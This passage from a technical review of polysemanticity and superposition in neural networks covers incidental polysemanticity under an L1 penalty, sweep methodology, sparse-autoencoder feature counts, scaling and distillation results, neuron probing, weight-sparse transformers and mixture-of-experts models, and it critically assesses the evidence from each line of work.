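Neurons can end up shared even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and traces it to the random initial weights. The preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* analyzes the mechanism in a ReLU output model with no biases and at least as many neurons as features. Each training input has exactly one active feature, with value 1.

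Training also penalises the sum of the absolute activations in the narrow layer, known as an L1 penalty. The penalty gives the layer a privileged basis, so its entries count as neurons. With penalty strength β, the loss is

L = Σ_i [(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i·W_j)² + β Σ_k |W_ik|]

where W_ik is the weight between feature i and neuron k. Apart from constant factors, the first term makes each weight grow at a rate of (1 − ‖W_i‖²)|W_ik|, while the penalty shrinks it at the constant rate β. Weights larger than β/(1 − ‖W_i‖²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as small weights disappear, until the feature has only one neuron left. Usually it is the neuron that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

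Two features collide if their largest initial weights are on the same neuron. With n features and m neurons, any given pair collides with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/(2m) ≈ n²/(2m)

In half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. In the other half, the signs are opposite. The ReLU then removes the interference, as it does for any antipodal pair, so the neuron ends up representing both features. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/(4m).

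For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Trained networks between these widths followed the trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The theory is incomplete because it does not derive how likely the largest initial weight is to stay the largest while features interfere. The predicted number falls below one only when the layer width m exceeds n²/4, or about 16,000 neurons for n = 256 features, so widening a layer is an inefficient way to remove accidental sharing.

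In this model, the shared solution is also optimal. No two features are active together, so sharing a neuron causes no errors, and the penalty is the same whether two features share one neuron or each has its own. One reader objected that the result probably depends on this assumption and predicted far less polysemanticity if features could occur together. The reply was that the result does depend on it, but that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

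The writer's own reasoning suggests that the penalty can preserve an accidental pair even when its features sometimes occur together. If one feature's vector turns by a small angle δ towards a spare neuron, the errors on inputs with both features active fall in proportion to δ², but the penalty rises in proportion to δ because the feature now activates two neurons. For small enough angles, the penalty rises by more than the errors fall, so the pair is a local minimum although separate neurons would be better. Without a penalty there is no such barrier, which fits Bal's control networks, where accidental sharing disappeared with longer training.

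Lecomte and colleagues also find that noise in the neurons' activity can cause incidental polysemanticity, so an explicit penalty is not the only cause. Because the sharing depends on chance and on the course of training, changing that course might undo it. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further. Each copy might then specialise in one feature, but the post does not test this.

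Finding that a neuron is polysemantic is therefore not enough to determine why it is. Shi and colleagues point out that a list of the features a neuron responds to does not establish the layer's geometry or how many features the layer holds. Recovering more features than the layer has dimensions would be stronger evidence that it holds more features than it could represent separately.

### What a sweep has to control

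A boundary found in a sweep is a property of the task only if it stays in place when the training procedure changes. Jermyn and colleagues found one that did not stay in place. As they varied the feature density, the number of monosemantic neurons was highest at a density of about 0.03 and fell on both sides. On the dense side, the number began to fall when an average of 16 features were active, a quarter of the number of input dimensions, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained at around 128 active features. They expected a change in this range because compressed sensing no longer allows exact recovery there.

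The drop in monosemantic neurons on the sparse side came largely from the training schedule. Rare features take longer to learn, so the initial negative bias had mostly decayed before the network learned them. With slower decay and longer training, more neurons became monosemantic at these densities.

Training every network in a sweep for the same number of steps therefore puts those with sparser features at a disadvantage. If only inputs with both features active can separate an accidental pair, the number of steps may have to grow as 1/p² instead of 1/p. A fixed dataset can also contain few examples in which features are active together. Neubauer and Assis trained each network on 1,024 examples, and at S = 0.993 only about 35 of them would contain more than one active feature.

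Training may be unfinished even when the loss curve is flat. When Jermyn and colleagues gave features very unequal frequencies, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had visibly stopped falling. Neurons were probably still becoming dedicated to the rarest features, with almost no effect on the loss.

Starting runs from several candidate solutions can show where the training history matters. If networks that start as pentagons and networks that start as antipodal pairs change shape at the same density, the boundary probably does not depend on the starting solution. If they change at different densities, the losses must be compared directly to tell which solution is better between those densities. In Neubauer and Assis's experiments, a sweep that started only from antipodal pairs would often have missed the hexagon at the sparse end.

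The number of seeds matters for the same reason. If 5% of runs reach the best solution, the chance that every run misses it is 86% with three runs, 60% with ten and less than 1% with a hundred. The success rate can also vary with sparsity, which can shift an apparent boundary even when every setting gets the same number of runs. Near a boundary, the spread between runs can hide the difference in loss between solutions. At S = 0.892, Neubauer and Assis found that losses varied more among networks of the same shape than between pentagons and four-cornered shapes.

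Keeping the best run, as Elhage and colleagues did with their 1,000 small networks, estimates the lowest-loss solution, while the full set of runs shows what training usually does. An average over runs may not describe either one. If half of the networks form antipodal pairs and half form pentagons, the average capacity of a represented feature lies between 1/2 and 2/5, a value that no feature in either group has.

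Choosing the run with the lowest loss does not help when solutions tie. Jermyn and colleagues' networks had nearly equal losses but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so picking the best one would have been almost arbitrary. In such cases, a sweep has to report the full range of polysemanticity among the runs with near-lowest loss.

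## Evidence from trained language and vision models

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters chose the features. In a trained language or vision model, researchers know how wide each layer is, but not how many features its inputs contain or how often each one is active. So they cannot place the layer directly on a diagram of density against compression ratio.

Studies of trained models cannot assume that features are independent. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons that features share dimensions, which are that they rarely occur together or that they are related. The days of the week, for example, may lie in a common subspace because the model uses their order. A count of features per dimension does not distinguish between these two kinds of sharing.

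The evidence therefore rests on substitutes for the true features. Some researchers use directions that a second network extracts, and others use tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Still others choose recognisable properties in advance and look for neurons that respond to them.

### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training loss penalises reconstruction error and the total activation of the dictionary entries, so most entries are inactive on any given input. The entries serve as estimates of the layer's features.

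*Superposition as Lossy Compression* turns these estimates into a single number. Let a_i be entry i's share of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares,

F = exp(−Σ_i a_i log a_i)

Five entries with equal shares give an effective number of features, F, of 5, while three entries with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give about 2.8. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means there are more effective features than neurons.

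The paper interprets F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. But F can be too low when shares are very unequal. Three features with shares of 98%, 1% and 1% give F = 1.1, although three dimensions are needed to keep them orthogonal. A layer of two dimensions would score 0.56 even if it held all three, so a score below 1 doesn't rule out sharing among rare features.

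To validate the measure, the paper trained a sparse autoencoder on each of 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. The scores correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the toy models' own weights. This shows that the measure ranks models well, but not that its absolute counts are right. In a separate test on a small network, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, unless a weak penalty on activation let the autoencoder keep splitting features into smaller ones. The paper recommends comparing networks under identical settings.

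The study's language model was Pythia-70M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI. The number of effective features was highest in an early feed-forward layer, fell through the middle of the network and rose again before the end. The paper gives the peak as 5,600 in one place and 10,000, or 20 per neuron, in another. The second figure implies a layer of about 500 units, which matches the 512 numbers the feed-forward block outputs rather than the roughly 2,000 neurons inside it. The result therefore concerns output dimensions more than neurons.

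In small transformers that reverse or sort sequences, by contrast, the number of effective features never clearly exceeded the number of dimensions, even when the activations were compressed into fewer dimensions. Further compression removed features and eventually ruined performance. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that these tasks use their features on most inputs, which leaves no room for features to share dimensions. This fits the toy models, although the experiment did not vary sparsity.

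The vision experiments tested whether superposition also makes image classifiers vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to the input. If it does, training against such changes should reduce the number of effective features. This training reduced the number in single-layer classifiers with 8 neurons or filters, but increased it in the widest ones, which had 512 neurons or 64 filters. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, the increase also grew with width, which ranged from a quarter to twice the standard across four versions. These results show that width affects how many features a network uses under a given demand, but they do not show how many neurons are dedicated.

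### Loss and width in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how sharing changes the benefit of a wider layer. They used the ReLU output model with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency. They call superposition weak when the layer represents about as many features as it has dimensions, which is close to dedication, and strong when it represents nearly all the features.

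The same data produced weak or strong superposition depending on weight decay, a training step that normally shrinks every weight a little. Ordinary weight decay gave weak superposition, while a negative setting that pulled each feature vector towards length 1 gave strong superposition. This agrees with the earlier two-feature experiment with a penalty on weights. A network's position on the diagram therefore depends on its optimiser as well as on its data and width.

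With weak superposition, the loss comes mostly from the features the layer leaves out. If the i-th most frequent feature has a density proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls with width m roughly as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%. With strong superposition, doubling the width halves the loss, as it does above the critical width. This halving held for several frequency distributions, up to an α of about 1.5, above which the loss fell faster. Strong superposition also gave a lower loss than weak superposition at the same width.

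Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's vector. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss with

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

where L₀ is the part that does not depend on model size. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, for which weak superposition would predict almost no improvement with width. If tokens are the right features, the exponent clearly favours strong superposition.

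Tokens are a convenient choice, but a language model has to be able to predict every token in its vocabulary, so full representation is unsurprising. By the critical-width formula, about 11 dimensions would suffice for 50,000 tokens that occur one at a time, though the formula assumes equal frequencies and many active features. The overlaps are also weak evidence, because random vectors in m dimensions have the same mean squared overlap of 1/m.

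The exponent has other possible explanations. Larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider, so the fit doesn't show that width alone lowers the loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that the losses due to width and depth fall at similar rates. They also cite an earlier model in which loss falls as 1/m because many noisy parameters perform the same task, but they consider it less relevant to language models.

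### Narrower students

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) provides a cleaner test by changing the width and keeping the depth fixed. It uses distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a trained teacher. The teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, each 1,024 wide. The five students also had 24 layers, but their widths ranged from 128 to 1,024.

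Sarkar and Deka assume that a student of width m can hold m/(p log(1/p)) features at density p, the same expression as in the critical-width formula. The student keeps the most important features, and each feature it drops adds a fixed amount to the loss. They trained sparse autoencoders on the teacher to estimate the number of features and their density. For the middle layer they measured, they estimated 28,665 features, with 218 active on average, which gives a critical width of 1,065.

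Each student's loss levelled off at a different floor. The last column shows how much of each floor is attributed to dropped features, after fitting one scale factor.

| Student width | Features that should fit | Loss floor (nats per token) | Part due to dropped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 1.320 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 1.008 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.733 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.652 | 0.014 |
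| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.586 | 0.001 |

The full-width student has the teacher's architecture, so the teacher's weights would give it a loss of zero. Its floor of 0.586 must therefore come from training. Sarkar and Deka add this floor as a baseline to the prediction for every width. The main difficulty is that training may not add the same amount to every student's loss.

With the baseline included, the prediction explains 99.3% of the variance in the five floors. A power law in width, which uses no measurement of features, explains 99.8%, though it has one more fitted parameter. Any smooth curve that falls and then flattens would probably fit about as well. The experiment has no student wider than 1,065, so it cannot show whether anything changes at the critical width.

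The critical width of 1,065 is uncertain because, in the formula, it depends mainly on the number of active features, which depends on the autoencoder's penalty. If the penalty had left 100 entries active instead of 218, out of the same total, the critical width would be about 570. For an earlier layer, the paper gives two averages for the number of active features, 235 and about 7,400. Using the larger one would raise that layer's critical width from about 1,150 to 10,600.

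Sarkar and Deka also tested the formula on 48 toy settings with known features. Predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.93, so the formula ranked the settings well, but its absolute predictions were poor. They report a mean percentage error of 93.9% in the body of the paper, although they claim a median accuracy above 93% in the abstract.

Simple classifiers trained on the activations of students with a width of 128 recognised French, computer code or legal text about as well as those trained on the teacher's activations. Sarkar and Deka suggest that narrow students lose thousands of fine-grained features but keep enough to identify broad topics. They did not check which individual features the students had lost.

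### Which features have their own neurons

The evidence so far concerns how many features a layer holds, not which neurons respond to them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 recognisable features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained a classifier, or probe, that could use at most k neurons. If a probe can detect the feature from a single neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to it.

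In the early layers of language models, some neurons responded to word pairs such as "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly all other token combinations observed. The toy networks that gave each feature its own set of neurons work in a similar way. Word pairs are well suited to sharing neurons because only one pair can end at a given token, so two pairs never activate the shared neurons at the same token.

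In middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. Silencing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by 0.2% in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues had expected contexts to have dedicated neurons because contexts are important and can occur alongside many other features. The contrast with word pairs fits the toy models' results, but contexts and word pairs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of density.

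They also considered early layers more crowded because the neurons there combined large input weights with strongly negative biases, as in an idealised model of superposition. This evidence is ambiguous, because moderately negative biases went with monosemantic neurons in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues. The high feature count in an early layer of Pythia-70M is better evidence that early layers are more crowded, because it comes from a different method.

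As the models grew, single neurons became better at identifying programming languages and facts about people. Their ability to identify parts of speech and word pairs changed little. Some features may have a dedicated neuron in a small model but not in a larger one. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capital letters in the larger model then needs several neurons, although each one is more specific.

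This makes a poor single-neuron result hard to interpret, because the feature may be in superposition or may be a combination of features that each have their own neuron. A good result is not conclusive either, because the neuron can also respond to features too rare to appear in the test data. As in the scaling study, the larger models were deeper as well as wider.

### Why sparse activations may not be enough

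Letting only a few neurons fire at a time may not be enough to give rare features their own neurons in a language model. Language models usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token, whereas most of the toy models minimise squared error. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that cross-entropy rewards polysemantic neurons even when activations are sparse.

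A hypothetical example shows how sharing neurons can give a lower loss than dedicating them. Suppose there are 100 equally common contexts, each followed by a different token, and ten neurons, exactly one of which is on at a time. If nine contexts get a neuron each and the other 91 share the tenth, the prediction is perfect for the nine and a guess among 91 tokens for the rest, so the average loss is 0.91 × log 91, or about 4.1. If each neuron instead covers ten contexts, every prediction is a guess among ten tokens, and the loss is log 10, or about 2.3.

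Squared error on the predicted probabilities would be 0.9 in both cases. Cross-entropy distinguishes them because it heavily penalises giving the correct token a very low probability. The better layer has ten polysemantic neurons, although only one is active at a time. It does not have superposition in the usual sense, because a neuron's ten contexts all produce the same activation and no readout could separate them.

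Liu and colleagues suggest that, under cross-entropy loss, a rare token may benefit from a vector that points away from those of other tokens, because the model can then lower the rare token's probability when the others are likely. The model could not do this if the rare token had no vector. Cross-entropy may therefore help explain why language models seem to have strong superposition without the negative weight decay that the toy models needed.

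### Forcing most weights to zero

A feature that uses five neurons needs more connections than a feature that uses one, so limiting the number of nonzero weights, rather than activations, should favor keeping features separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They also required three quarters of the activations at each location to be zero.

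For each of 20 simple prediction tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as possible while still reaching a target loss, then counted the connections that remained. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in weight-sparse models than in dense models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing a string in Python had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One channel detected quotation marks, and another was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. The second channel resembles an antipodal pair, though the type of quote could also be considered a single feature with two values. Only some of the nodes in the circuit responded to one thing across the whole training data.

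Gao and colleagues varied width and the number of nonzero weights separately. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but a higher overall loss. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, widening the model gave smaller circuits and a lower loss. The wider model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron, and the outcome matches the toy result that extra width makes it easier to dedicate neurons to single features. However, circuit size measures dedication only indirectly, because a small circuit can still contain neurons that serve other functions on other inputs.

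Greater weight sparsity also made activations sparser, as measured by kurtosis, in the model's residual stream, the running sum that connects its layers. High kurtosis here means that each channel is usually near zero and occasionally large, as one would expect if channels respond to individual rare features. This does not conflict with the quadratic toy model, in which higher kurtosis favoured sharing, because that result concerns the kurtosis of the input features, not of the layer's activations.

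Some nodes remained polysemantic, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition within small groups of nodes may always be useful, or that their models were still too narrow. The models were thousands of units wide, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of units. Widening the models would take even more computation, and weight-sparse models already need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability.

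*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the comparison to single weights. It tested one of these coding models, along with a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories and Pythia-70M as a dense control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an interpretation that passed the paper's checks, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. An interpretable weight is weaker evidence of a dedicated neuron than a monosemantic neuron is, because a neuron can combine several interpretable inputs.

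### Splitting a layer into experts

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by dividing a layer into separate blocks, called experts, and routing each input to only a few of them. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, propose that the share of experts in use explains superposition in such models better than feature sparsity does. They reason that a layer that computes everything on every input wastes computation when features are rare. Superposition reduces this waste by sharing neurons among features, and routing reduces it by skipping experts whose features are absent.

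Chaudhari and colleagues used toy models in which each expert is a small ReLU output model. With 100 equally important features, they compared a dense layer of 20 dimensions with layers that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Each dimension held fewer features as the number of experts grew. The dense layer had the lowest loss at every sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. The researchers describe the experts' features as more monosemantic, by which they mean less superposition, not alignment with neurons.

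The comparison does not support treating the share of experts in use as the controlling variable. That share was 1/4, 1/5 and 1/4 in the three layers, so it hardly changed while superposition fell. The number of experts and the size of each one did change.

In redrawn phase diagrams for two or three features, the boundaries stayed sharp in the dense models, but most of the changes became gradual with several experts. However, each expert was as wide as the whole dense layer, so adding experts also added dimensions. With two experts of one dimension each, two features don't need to share a dimension. Sharing was still necessary when there were three features, and the boundaries were still mostly blurred. Less stable training may account for some of the blurring, since the losses also varied more from one setting to the next.

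Feature sparsity probably still matters inside each expert. The router changes which inputs an expert receives, and so how often its features are active and how often they occur together. In principle, a model could remove interference completely by having one expert for every possible set of active features, but with 100 features and exactly five active at a time, it would need about 75 million experts.

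Networks with trained routers, 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each had enough dimensions to give every feature its own. But with standard random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature monosemantically, and the totals work out to about seven monosemantic features per network. Starting the router with assigned features raised this number, so the training procedure affected the outcome here too.

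*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applied probes like those of Gurnee and colleagues to mixture-of-experts and dense models, including several from the OLMo family. Probes that used a single neuron often scored close to the maximum in the experts but much lower in dense models. The gap shrank as probes used more neurons, which suggests that dense models represent the same concepts but spread them over more neurons.

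The paper attributes this to sparse routing, but total width could also be a cause. A mixture-of-experts model usually has many more neurons than a dense model with the same computation per token. With more neurons, a layer can more easily dedicate neurons to single features, and a search for the best single neuron has more candidates. Separating these causes would require models with the same total number of neurons that differ only in how many experts each token uses.
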